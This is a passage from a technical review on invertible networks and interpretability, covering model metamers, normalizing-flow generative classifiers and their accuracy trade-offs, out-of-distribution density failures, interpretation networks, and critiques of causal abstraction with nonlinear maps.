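In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied what many ordinary networks ignore. For ten image classifiers, they searched for inputs that match a natural image at a chosen layer, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done, but without a penalty on unnatural images. They then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. People could usually recognise the object in images matched at early layers, but they did little better than chance on images matched at the last layers, even though the classifiers still gave these the same label as the original image. Networks trained without labels and networks for recognising speech had the same problem. Changes to training made the images and sounds more recognisable, but never as recognisable as natural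 ones.

Other networks often failed to recognise these images too, and their accuracy predicted human accuracy. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, in addition to those the task requires. In line with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to the late layers of several networks at once can look natural.

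However, so many images share the same features that the search method can determine what people see. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that different loss functions for the search could lead to very different conclusions about the same networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search for images as different as possible from the original. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than metamers of the kind Feather and colleagues used, even though the metamers were closer to the originals. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that a network ignores some important difference, but not that most images with the same features are unrecognisable.

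One can also calculate part of what some ordinary networks ignore. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) notes that in a ReLU network, any change in the null space of the first weight matrix leaves the answer the same, and such changes can make an image unrecognisable. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, use the Jacobian of a transformer to move between inputs it treats as equivalent.

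In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) study the null space of the last layer, the closest counterpart to nuisance variables. They removed the null-space part of each image's features and used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to estimate how far the meaning had moved from the name of the class. Relative to other kinds of variation, DinoViT, a vision transformer, had less class information in its null space than the other four networks, including ResNet50. But an ordinary network isn't bijective, so the altered features may not belong to any image. The measurements come from the logits and CLIP's features, and the accompanying pictures only illustrate the results.

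In *Show Me What You Don't Know*, Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026) look for realistic images that a network can't tell apart. They guide a pretrained image generator towards the network's features for a given image. The generator tends to produce realistic images, which answers the objection that the classifier would never encounter them, but the features match only approximately. In one test, they trained two classifiers on chest X-rays, then generated scans that had nearly the same five logits as the original under one classifier. The other classifier often gave a different diagnosis. In some of the scans generated for the weaker classifier, the better one detected signs of an enlarged heart that the original did not have.

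They also examined the vision encoder of Qwen-2B, a model that answers questions about images, using an X-ray of a patient whose heart was on the right side of the body. In the generated scans they show, the heart is on the usual left side. Rousselot and colleagues conclude that the encoder records the heart's position weakly or not at all, which would explain why the full model describes such patients as having normal anatomy. But a generator that has seen few hearts on the right would also tend to put them on the left, and it could do so here because the generated scans match the original's features only approximately. Comparing the encoder's features for an ordinary scan and its mirror image would distinguish between the two explanations.

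## What does modelling the whole input add, and what accuracy does it cost?

A classifier that learns only from labels gives no sign that an input is unlike its training data. A digit classifier shown a photograph of a shoe still assigns the ten digits probabilities that add up to 100%. A generative classifier models how likely the input is under each class and picks the class with the highest likelihood. An invertible network suits this task because it computes an exact probability density for every input.

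### From features to class scores

As in any normalizing flow, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of an input as the density of its features multiplied by |det J(x)|, the factor by which T stretches volume at that point. For example, if T multiplies a single input number by 3, inputs between 0.50 and 0.51 become features between 1.50 and 1.53. Both intervals contain the same cases and therefore have the same probability, but the input interval is a third as wide, so its density is three times as high.

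Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, and Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, turn this into a classifier by giving each class y its own Gaussian in the feature space. Its centre μ_y is learned along with the network, and its variance is 1 in every direction. The score of a class is the density

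q(x|y) = N(T(x); μ_y, 1) · |det J(x)|,

where N(z; μ, 1) is the density at z of a Gaussian centred on μ. To get class probabilities, one multiplies each score by the frequency of its class and divides by the total. The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the nearest centre, as in ECINN.

For example, suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, A centred on (−1, 0) and B on (1, 0), and the determinant is 1.

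| Features | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.097 | 0.097 | 50% |
| (0, 6) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% |
| (3, 6) | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.8% |

The input at (0, 0) fits both classes and the one at (0, 6) fits neither, but both inputs have the same probabilities because these depend only on the ratio of the scores. The input at (3, 6) also fits neither class, yet its probabilities suggest near certainty.

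Most directions in the feature space still have no effect on the choice of class. With 1,000 classes, the differences between the centres span at most 999 directions, while an ImageNet image has 150,528 features. But in a model that fits the data perfectly, the other directions cannot hold a second copy of the class, unlike the nuisance variables of the digit network. All the Gaussians have the same shape, so the features in those directions have the same distribution for every class. Swapping these features between two images would then give another realistic image, normally of the same class as the image that supplied the logits. How close a real network comes to this depends on how much weight training gives to modelling the images.

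### A loss with two aims

Such a network classifies poorly if it is trained in the obvious way, by maximising the score of the correct class. On CIFAR-10, Ardizzone and colleagues measured an error of 61.75% with this method, against 6.51% for an ordinary ResNet with the same number of parameters. Their network used 4.81 bits per colour value, or about 14,800 bits per image, and the label adds at most 3.3 bits. The loss can therefore be very low even if the network makes almost no use of the label. The loss also moves each image's features towards the centre of the correct class but not away from the other centres, so the centres tend to converge.

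Their remedy starts from the information bottleneck, an older idea for learning features that keep only what is useful for a task:

L = I(x; z) − β I(y; z).

Minimising this loss removes information about the input x from the features z while keeping information about the label y. β sets the balance between the two.

For an invertible network, the first term is infinite, because the features determine the input exactly and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. This makes the loss infinite for any weights, so it can't guide training. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add random noise ε to the input, so that the features T(x + ε) determine x only approximately. For a normally distributed number with variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves about 3.3 bits of information, and noise of 0.001 leaves about 10. On CIFAR-10 they use noise of 0.001, about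 a quarter of the gap between neighbouring colour values. They drop the part of the loss that grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

The word "bottleneck" is a little misleading here. Because T is invertible, T(x + ε) contains exactly as much information about x as x + ε does, so no choice of weights can remove any. Training instead lowers an estimate of the information that uses the model's densities in place of the true ones. For small noise, the estimate exceeds the true value by the model's misfit to the data, so lowering it means modelling the noisy images better. The term turns into the ordinary loss of a normalizing flow, and the whole loss becomes

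L = −log q(x) − β log q(y|x),

where q(x) is the average of the class scores, weighted by class frequency, and q(y|x) is the probability of the correct label. The first term rewards a good model of the images regardless of class. The second is the usual cross-entropy, and it supplies the missing push away from the wrong centres.

With β = 1, the two logarithms combine into the score of the correct class, so this is the same training that failed. A useful β has to be much larger, so both papers rescale it to get convenient numbers. Ardizzone and colleagues divide the first term by the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The β = 1 in the ImageNet results below is also rescaled, and it gives the label far more weight than the plain score does.

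### The trade-off on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues built a network of affine coupling blocks that follows the layout of ResNet-50 wherever invertibility allows. They trained it with eight settings of β, the weight in the loss, from density modelling alone to classification alone. The networks date from 2020, but because they differ only in β, the experiment measures the trade-off directly.

| Training | Accuracy | Bits per colour value | Overconfidence |
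|---|---|---|---|
| Density term alone (β = 0) | – | 2.59 | – |
| β = 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 3.87 |
| β = 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 4.13 |
| β = 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 | 4.31 |
| β = 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 4.73 |
| β = 16 | 75.54% | 17.43 | 4.15 |
| β = 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 4.94 |
| Classification term alone | 76.27% | 47.01 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – | 6.75 |

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the top answer is correct. Bits per colour value measure how well the network models images, and lower is better. Overconfidence is the error rate among predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest that rate should be. A value of 3.87 means that about 1.2% of these predictions are wrong.

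Without any density modelling, the invertible network is 1.13 points less accurate than ResNet-50, despite using about twice the parameters and computation. This gap may not be due to invertibility alone, since the networks also differ in width and some details of training. Adding density modelling lowers accuracy by a further 0.09 points at β = 32, 2.58 at β = 4 and 8.97 at β = 1. The 0.09-point drop is too small to mean much, because each result comes from a single network.

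On CIFAR-10, by contrast, invertibility raised the error more than the generative aim did. The ordinary ResNet had an error of 6.51%, and the invertible network trained only to classify had 8.72%. Giving the rescaled density term equal weight raised this to 10.27%.

Mackowiak and colleagues describe their classifier as nearly on a par with ResNet-50 when they tune it for accuracy, but with that tuning it hardly models images at all. A model that treated all 256 levels of a colour value as equally likely would need only 8 bits to encode each value. The networks with β = 4 or higher need more than that on real photographs. Only those with β = 1 and β = 2 need fewer, and they are 10.1 and 5.7 points less accurate than ResNet-50. Newer flows based on transformers model images much better and might improve the trade-off.

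Overconfidence rises with β, apart from a dip at 16. But modelling the images can't explain all of the improvement over ResNet-50, because more than half of it is already present without the density term. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect that the layout of the feature space, in which similar classes overlap, contributes to the improvement. They also trained the invertible networks with slightly softened labels, which discourage extreme confidence and may have helped.

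### Explanations built into the model

Mackowiak and colleagues use the class centres to visualise a decision. They plot an image's features relative to the line between the centres of its two most probable classes, and draw a circle around each centre that contains most of that class. An image between two overlapping circles is ambiguous, and one far from both is unusual. The plot uses only the space spanned by the centres of the top five classes, so an image can look typical in it and still be unusual in the thousands of other directions.

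Distances between centres also show which classes the model treats as similar. The centres for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are about 1.7 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an expected uncertainty of 20% when choosing between the two. One can also compare the readout weights of an ordinary classifier, but they don't translate into an expected uncertainty in this way.

A third explanation is a heatmap of the image regions that support a class. The last convolutional features form a grid of 7 × 7 positions. ResNet-50 averages over this grid, while the invertible network applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites it as 49 patterns. Because the transform preserves distances, the squared distance to a class centre and the logarithm of the class probability both split exactly into 49 parts, one for each position. In one photograph of a bird, the head supported "limpkin", while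 the feathers gave more support to an eagle or vulture.

The sum is exact, but each heatmap's appearance depends on how a normalising term shared by all classes is distributed over the grid. Mackowiak and colleagues choose the distribution that gives the best contrast. The difference between two classes' heatmaps doesn't depend on this choice, so it is safer to interpret than either map alone. Each position in the grid also responds to a wide area of the photograph, so a bright square doesn't prove that the evidence lies exactly there.

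Ardizzone and colleagues also drew random features from a class's Gaussian and inverted them into images. For "frog", they got only textures, and they conclude that the classifier uses nothing else to recognise frogs. The images suggest that texture is enough for the classifier to answer "frog", but they don't show that shape has no effect. One could test that by changing a frog's shape while keeping its texture.

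### Little gain in robustness

Mackowiak and colleagues found that generative classifiers did not cope better with altered images on ImageNet, although earlier work on simple datasets had suggested they would. They tested 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and summarised the errors in a score where lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 78.2, the best invertible network scored 83.1, and the invertible network with β = 1 scored 98.5. Corruption did reduce the invertible networks' certainty slightly more than it reduced ResNet-50's.

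They were also better at detecting corrupted images. Mackowiak and colleagues flagged images whose density was unusually low or unusually high. Their measure was the probability that a random corrupted image is rated more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.74 at β = 2 and 0.44 without the density term. Even at β = 2, the results ranged from 0.985 for one type of noise to 0.309 for snow, so the detector tended to rate snowy images as more normal than clean ones.

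Deliberate attacks could still make an invertible classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded every time, though they had to change images about twice as much as for ResNet-50. With β = 1 and β = 2, the networks were 100% confident in the wrong answer, even when the attack didn't aim for high confidence. This can happen for the same reason that a poor fit to both classes still gave 99.8% in the third row of the example.

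The researchers could detect many of these attacks from the image's density, but an attacker can also target the detector. When the researchers tried this, detection became less reliable, and it fell well below chance for the networks with weaker density models. The altered images had lower contrast, which raises an image's density and so offset the reduction caused by the attack's noise.

### High densities for unfamiliar images

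The effect of contrast is part of a larger problem. Flows can give higher densities to images unlike their training data than to new images of the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) brought this to light in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Glow needed 3.46 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for house numbers, so it gave the house numbers a higher density, by about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits. Averaging five networks didn't help, and two other types of generative model had the same problem.

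A flow trained on house numbers doesn't show the same failure in reverse, and gives CIFAR-10 images lower densities, as it should. Single-colour images had the highest densities of all, at 0.59 bits per colour value for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

This can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose each training input consists of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The log density of each number is a constant minus half its square. For other data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the average log density is higher by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 per number, or 1,152 in total. The all-zero input has the highest density, but the model would practically never generate anything near it, because density is probability per unit of volume and there is very little volume near that point.

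Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10 in this sense, with about the same mean colours but less variation. They confirmed that making images greyer raises their density. In the original Glow, the higher density of house numbers came from the determinant, but the problem persisted in a version whose determinant was the same for every image. Their mathematical explanation covers only the constant-determinant version and relies on a rough approximation.

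Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a more general identity, due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For familiar data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model M, the average log density of P minus that of Q is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model fits the data, and the entropy H measures how spread out the data are. In the example, this gives 0.318 − 0 − 0.693 = −0.375 per number. The model fits the unfamiliar data worse, as it should, but the lower entropy of those data outweighs the worse fit.

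### What flows learn about images

Entropy doesn't explain why a flow assigns such high density to house numbers without ever having seen any. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) shows how the coupling blocks contribute. A block increases the density by scaling its numbers up, but the resulting features must stay close to zero to be probable under the Gaussian. It can do both if its shift network predicts each number accurately, leaving only a small remainder to scale up. With the usual checkerboard division, the easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours, which works for almost any picture with smooth areas, whatever it shows.

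Making the blocks predict one half of an image from the other half didn't remove the problem. The first block encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next block used it to recover the top. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore reproduce half of a digit. Dividing the image so that this information had to pass through more blocks, or narrowing the networks inside the blocks, reduced the problem. With these changes, the flow trained on clothing gave clothing higher densities than digits. For faces and house numbers, the narrower networks still gave house numbers slightly higher densities.

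Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training objective does not determine the density a flow assigns to unfamiliar images. For any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density has the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. Both have the same training loss, so which one a flow learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Flows can tell the datasets apart if training explicitly lowers the density of one of them, but this requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

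### Repairs, and their limits

One fix is to train a second flow and use the ratio of the two densities as the score. According to Kim and Yoon, Schirrmeister and others did this in 2020. If the second flow models images in general, the ratio largely cancels whatever makes all smooth images probable, but the method then depends on the choice of general images. Another fix, the typicality test, flags an image if its density is far above or below the training average, but it misses unfamiliar images whose densities are close to that average.

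Better flows have not solved the problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern continuous-time flow on CIFAR-10 and compared several tests, using the same measure of detection as above.

| Test | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Density corrected for image complexity | 0.782 | 0.615 |
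| Their test of the features | 0.946 | 0.671 |

The complexity correction uses the image's compressed file size. It failed badly for a flow trained on faces, with a score of 0.077 on images of house numbers.

Bomatter and colleagues examine the features instead of the density. If the flow has learned the data well, the 3,072 features of a familiar image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their test checks whether the features have the right spread of values and whether they form repeating patterns. Its false-alarm rate can be set using only familiar images. The test still flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn these into independent normal noise. It is also far from reliable when the unfamiliar images are less obviously different, scoring 0.671 on faces.

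Kim and Yoon add noise to images before measuring their density. A separate pretrained network compares each image with stored training images, and the less similar it is, the more noise they add. This put the densities in the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. But the method worked about as well when they removed the image and gave the flow only the noise. So the pretrained network must have identified the unfamiliar images, while the flow only measured how much noise was added.

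Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that flows do better on features from a pretrained classifier than on pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly, though the score for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was only 0.73. Recent work often applies flows to features. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the features of a frozen network that labels the parts of an image, and *Learning What's Real* (2026) uses a flow to rank unusual galaxies by their learned features.

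The problem also seems to occur mainly with images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows gave familiar data higher densities than unfamiliar data on tables of measurements, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines the reasons. *FlowGuard* (2026) looks for attempts to copy a model that protects energy systems. Even though its data are not images, it advises checking on the data at hand whether low or high densities indicate trouble.

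Modelling learned features instead of pixels makes explanation harder, because the flow's inverse then recovers only the other network's features. If that network isn't invertible, turning those features back into an image requires a search or a trained decoder.

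## Can an invertible network explain a model that is not invertible?

Most image models have no inverse. Training an invertible replacement produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original. One can instead leave the trained model unchanged and attach an INN to the features of one of its hidden layers. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses an INN this way. Hidden features usually mix several properties of an image, and the INN translates them into groups of numbers that each stand for one property.

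Let E be the part of the model up to the chosen layer and G the rest, so the model computes G(E(x)). The translator T turns the hidden features h = E(x) into z = T(h), which has as many numbers as h. To test how the model uses a property, we edit the corresponding numbers in z, translate the edited vector z* back into h* = T⁻¹(z*), and run G on h*.

For example, suppose h consists of the two numbers s + c and s − c, where s describes an object's shape and c its colour. If s = 3 and c = 1, h is (4, 2), and neither number gives the shape or the colour on its own. A translator that takes half the sum and half the difference produces z = (3, 1). Changing the colour to −2 and translating back gives h* = (1, 5). If G adds the two numbers in h, its output is 6 both before and after the edit, so G ignores colour.

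Because the inverse is exact, T⁻¹(T(h)) = h, so translating back and forth without an edit leaves the model's output unchanged. Any change in the output must then come from the edit, whereas with an approximate translator it could also come from the translator's error. However, invertibility doesn't guarantee that any image has the features h*. For example, if the layer ends in a ReLU, its features are never negative, but changing the colour to −4 would give h* = (−1, 7).

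### Defining concepts with pairs of images

The INN needs some reason to put shape in one number and colour in another. Esser and colleagues define each concept by pairs of images that share it, such as two photographs of the same kind of animal. They divide z into factors, one group of numbers for each concept, and train T so that every number follows a standard normal distribution. If images a and b share concept k, the loss treats each number in factor k of b as a draw from

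N(ρ z_k(a), 1 − ρ²),

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. It treats the other factors of b as unrelated to those of a. With ρ = 0.9, if a number in factor k is 2 for the first image, its expected value for the second is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. For any other factor, the expected value is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. T can therefore reduce the loss by putting what the images share into factor k and everything else into the other factors. Shrinking all the numbers to zero would not work, because the loss includes the determinant term of a normalizing flow, which penalises shrinking.

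T has to keep all the information in h, but nobody can supply pairs for every property of an image, so a residual factor holds whatever the named concepts leave over. Esser and colleagues choose the size of each factor from the correlation between the features of paired images. They tested this rule on two networks with 64 features, both trained on coloured handwritten digits. It assigned 12 numbers to the digit and 19 to colour for an autoencoder, compared with 22 and 11 for a classifier, which doesn't need colour. These sizes are only a relative guide, because the rule assigns some numbers even to a concept that the features barely record.

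If a concept has no labelled images, a user can draw two sketches, for instance one with round lines and one with angular lines. A style-transfer algorithm then redraws the training images in both styles to produce the pairs.

Esser and colleagues tested the digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate, by varying one factor at random while keeping the others fixed. They then translated each result back into the classifier's internal representation and ran the rest of the classifier. Changing the digit factor altered the predicted class, while changing the colour factor had little effect. The predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces depended on roundness but not on greyness. These tests measure the classifier's outputs, so they don't need a decoder to produce images.

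They do assume that a factor contains only its concept. Esser and colleagues also trained a translator for faces without any pairs, then defined a "beard" direction as the average difference between images with and without a beard. Like ECINN's class averages for lipstick, this direction includes whatever tends to accompany a beard. Moving along it also changed the apparent gender in three of the four examples they show.

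### Sampling what the model has discarded

The translator can only rearrange the information in h, so it can't show what the model discarded before that layer. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, add this information back from another source. They train an autoencoder to compress each image into a code a, usually of 128 numbers, and to restore the image from the code. The code contains most of what the model kept and most of what it discarded. A conditional INN then separates the two:

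v = t(a; h), a = t⁻¹(v; h).

The map t is a stack of coupling blocks that receive h as an extra input, and it is invertible in a for any fixed h. Training maximises the likelihood of the codes, which pushes v towards a standard normal distribution that doesn't depend on h.

To see what the model discarded from a photograph, one computes its features h, draws several random vectors v, converts each into a code with t⁻¹, and decodes the codes into images. Properties that h determines stay the same across the images, and the others vary.

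Suppose a code consists of a shape and a colour, and the model's only feature h is the shape. The INN might learn

v₁ = (a₁ − h)/0.1, v₂ = a₂.

For a photograph with h = 3, the random vector (0.5, −2) gives the code (3.05, −2), and (−1, 1) gives (2.9, 1). The colour varies freely while the shape stays close to 3. The shape still varies slightly because v has as many random numbers as the code has entries, even though h already determines one of those entries. The sampled images therefore produce only approximately the same features in the model, unlike the exchanged images of an invertible classifier, and one has to run the model on each sample to see how closely the features match.

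Rombach and colleagues compared the images they generated from AlexNet's features with those from a decoder trained to predict an image directly from the features, following a later method by Dosovitskiy and Brox. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

| Layer of AlexNet | Conditional INN | Direct decoder |
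|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Logits | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The direct decoder has to produce a single image even when the features fit many, and it fails almost completely when it receives only the class probabilities. The INN can sample one of the possible images each time. But FID measures realism, so a generator that produced random animals without using AlexNet's features could also score well. The table therefore doesn't show that the images reflect those features.

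### Glasses and coloured digits

FaceNet is a face-recognition model that places photographs of the same person close together in its feature space. Rombach and colleagues sampled 250 images for each of 100 photographs at several of FaceNet's layers. Variation among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and samples from deeper layers showed more changes of pose. But glasses remained visible in the samples from every layer, including the last.

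This doesn't prove that FaceNet records glasses, because the INN learns which codes tend to occur with which features. If the features recorded only age and gender, and older men wore glasses more often, samples for an older man would still often include glasses. Rombach and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They attached a translator of the earlier kind to the autoencoder's code, replaced one factor at a time with another person's, and gave the resulting pictures to FaceNet. Its features were particularly sensitive to changes in gender and glasses, and Rombach and colleagues suggest that it may fail to recognise people who put on glasses. This is better evidence than the samples if the edits changed little else.

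The same combination of methods can track how a model changes during training. Rombach and colleagues studied SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, as it learned to recognise randomly coloured digits. They measured how much of the variation in each factor the classifier's features explained.

| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

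In samples from the early checkpoint, the background stayed the same and the digit changed, while in samples from the later checkpoints, the digit usually stayed the same and the background changed. These results suggest that SqueezeNet had discarded most of the colour information before its last step, rather than keeping it until then and ignoring it.

### Adversarial examples and texture

Rombach and colleagues also visualised how an adversarial example affects each layer of ResNet-101. They altered a photograph of a Siamese cat with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered photograph looked almost the same as the original, but the classifier labelled it "mountain lion". For each layer, they computed v from the original photograph, combined it with the features of the altered one, and decoded the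 result. Because v stayed fixed, differences between the pictures came from the change in the features.

The pictures changed gradually with depth, from the original cat towards the wrong class. The share of the code's variation that v explained, which measures how much the layer discards, also increased with depth. Rombach and colleagues conclude that increasing invariance causes the vulnerability. The comparison doesn't establish this, because many other things also change from one layer to the next. In addition, any attack that changes the answer must have a large effect by the end of the network.

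One experiment tested an earlier hypothesis by Geirhos and others that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which the usual textures no longer identify the object. When the input was an ordinary photograph, the images generated from both networks' features showed the right class. When it was a patch of pure texture, the images generated from the standard network's features showed complete objects of the matching class. When it was a stylised image with misleading texture, the standard network's features produced the wrong object, while the features of the network trained on stylised images produced the right one. That network's features also produced suitable photographs from sketches.

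### What the decoder contributes

The complete objects that came from texture patches get much of their appearance from BigGAN, a separate image generator. For this experiment, Rombach and colleagues used BigGAN as the decoder and trained the INN only on images generated by BigGAN. BigGAN takes random numbers and a description of the class as input. If the features of a patch of fur resemble those of a bear, the INN only has to select a code for "bear", and BigGAN draws the legs and head. The picture is therefore evidence that ResNet-50 gives the patch features typical of bears, but not that those features contain a bear's shape.

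In the other experiments on photographs, a decoder trained with the autoencoder produces each image from a code of 128 numbers, although an image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values. If the code doesn't record a small watermark, the samples can't show whether the model relies on it.

Rombach and colleagues also restrict the method to codes that are likely for the training images, which deliberately excludes the noise-like inputs that a classifier may assign to the same class. This makes the pictures easier to interpret, but it can mislead when the input is an adversarial example. The altered cat still looked like a cat, and its features came from faint noise that the decoder wouldn't normally draw. The decoded picture helps explain the wrong answer by showing a natural animal that might have similar features, but that animal was not in the input.

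One can separate the decoder's contribution by running the model on the decoded images and comparing their features with the original ones. Repeating the experiment with another decoder would also show which details depend on the choice of decoder.

### When the map does the work

A more general objection is that a flexible enough INN may itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection for causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. If it does, corresponding interventions on the network and on the algorithm should have the same effect.

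One of their tasks is to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). A possible algorithm computes u, whether the first pair matches, and w, whether the second pair matches, and then compares u and w. If both pairs match, the answer is "yes". If we replace u with its value from another input whose first pair doesn't match, the answer becomes "no".

To make the same intervention in a network, we apply an invertible map φ to the hidden features of both inputs, copy the coordinates assigned to u from the second input to the first, then apply φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

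*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to learn φ by gradient descent. Its φ is a linear map that amounts to a rotation of the features. Sutter and colleagues replaced it with a RevNet, which can also transform the features nonlinearly. The choice of map matters for other methods too, since *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes many interpretability techniques in terms of such maps.

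Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any bijection, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. The interventions may only use values that actual inputs can produce.

| Assumption | Argument for it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable | Texts and digital images are | Continuous measurements |
| No two inputs have the same features at any layer | Untrained transformers almost surely satisfy it, ignoring rounding | Layers with ReLUs can merge inputs |
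| Every layer has features that lead to each possible answer | Language models seem to satisfy it in practice | Some models can't rank every word first |
| The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each | Large networks have many layers and neurons | Very small networks |
| The network solves the task | People rarely study a network that fails | Untrained networks |

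The proof makes every coordinate identify the whole input, which is possible because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Suppose input 7 has the coordinates (7, 7) and input 12 has (12, 12). Copying the first coordinate from input 12 to input 7 gives (12, 7), which no unaltered input produces, so we can choose freely where φ⁻¹ sends this point. If the algorithm answers "no" after the swap, we send the point to features for which the network also answers "no". Doing this for every possible swap makes the network match the algorithm perfectly, but φ is then essentially a table of the right answers.

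The theorem doesn't show whether training can find such a map. The proof defines φ point by point and doesn't require it to be continuous, whereas a RevNet is continuous and has limited size. Sutter and colleagues therefore also tested maps they could train.

### Matching untrained networks

The first experiment used a small network with three layers of 16 units, trained to above 99% accuracy on the comparison task. With a linear φ, the match with the algorithm above became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that u and w were easiest to find earlier in the network. With a ten-layer RevNet as φ, the match was almost perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map.

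With the most complex map, the interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that stores a copy of x₁ as its intermediate variable, all the maps stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give. Further experiments suggested that the features did contain x₁ and that the RevNet was too small to use it.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, for whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but RevNet maps achieved a perfect match between the algorithm and untrained models of every size. After training, the match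 was worse for the two smaller models, perhaps because their features had become harder for the map to use.

The untrained models couldn't do the task, so they can't have implemented the algorithm in any useful sense. But random weights can preserve the input well enough for φ to compute who gave the mango to whom, and φ⁻¹ can then produce features that make the model output the right name. A perfect score with such a map is therefore weak evidence about how the model itself works.

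### How to make a match informative

One reply is to limit the complexity of the map. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers matched it well only later in training, and the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task. The complexity needed for a good match is therefore more informative about training than the score of the most powerful map.

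But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit. A map that is too simple will miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, and they cite earlier evidence that such information exists. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Braun (2025) adds, in a different setting, that even when one network's activations linearly predict another's very well, the two may compute differently. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using rules from linguistics to decide which structures to look for in a language model. This narrows the set of algorithms, but a flexible map could still match one of them to an untrained model.

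A held-out test can reveal whether the map has memorised its training examples, provided the test changes something that the proposed algorithm doesn't depend on, such as the names in the sentences. A map that has captured the algorithm should still work after such a change. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed to generalise and scored low. An ordinary test set isn't enough, because the maps for untrained models did well on new sentences with familiar names.

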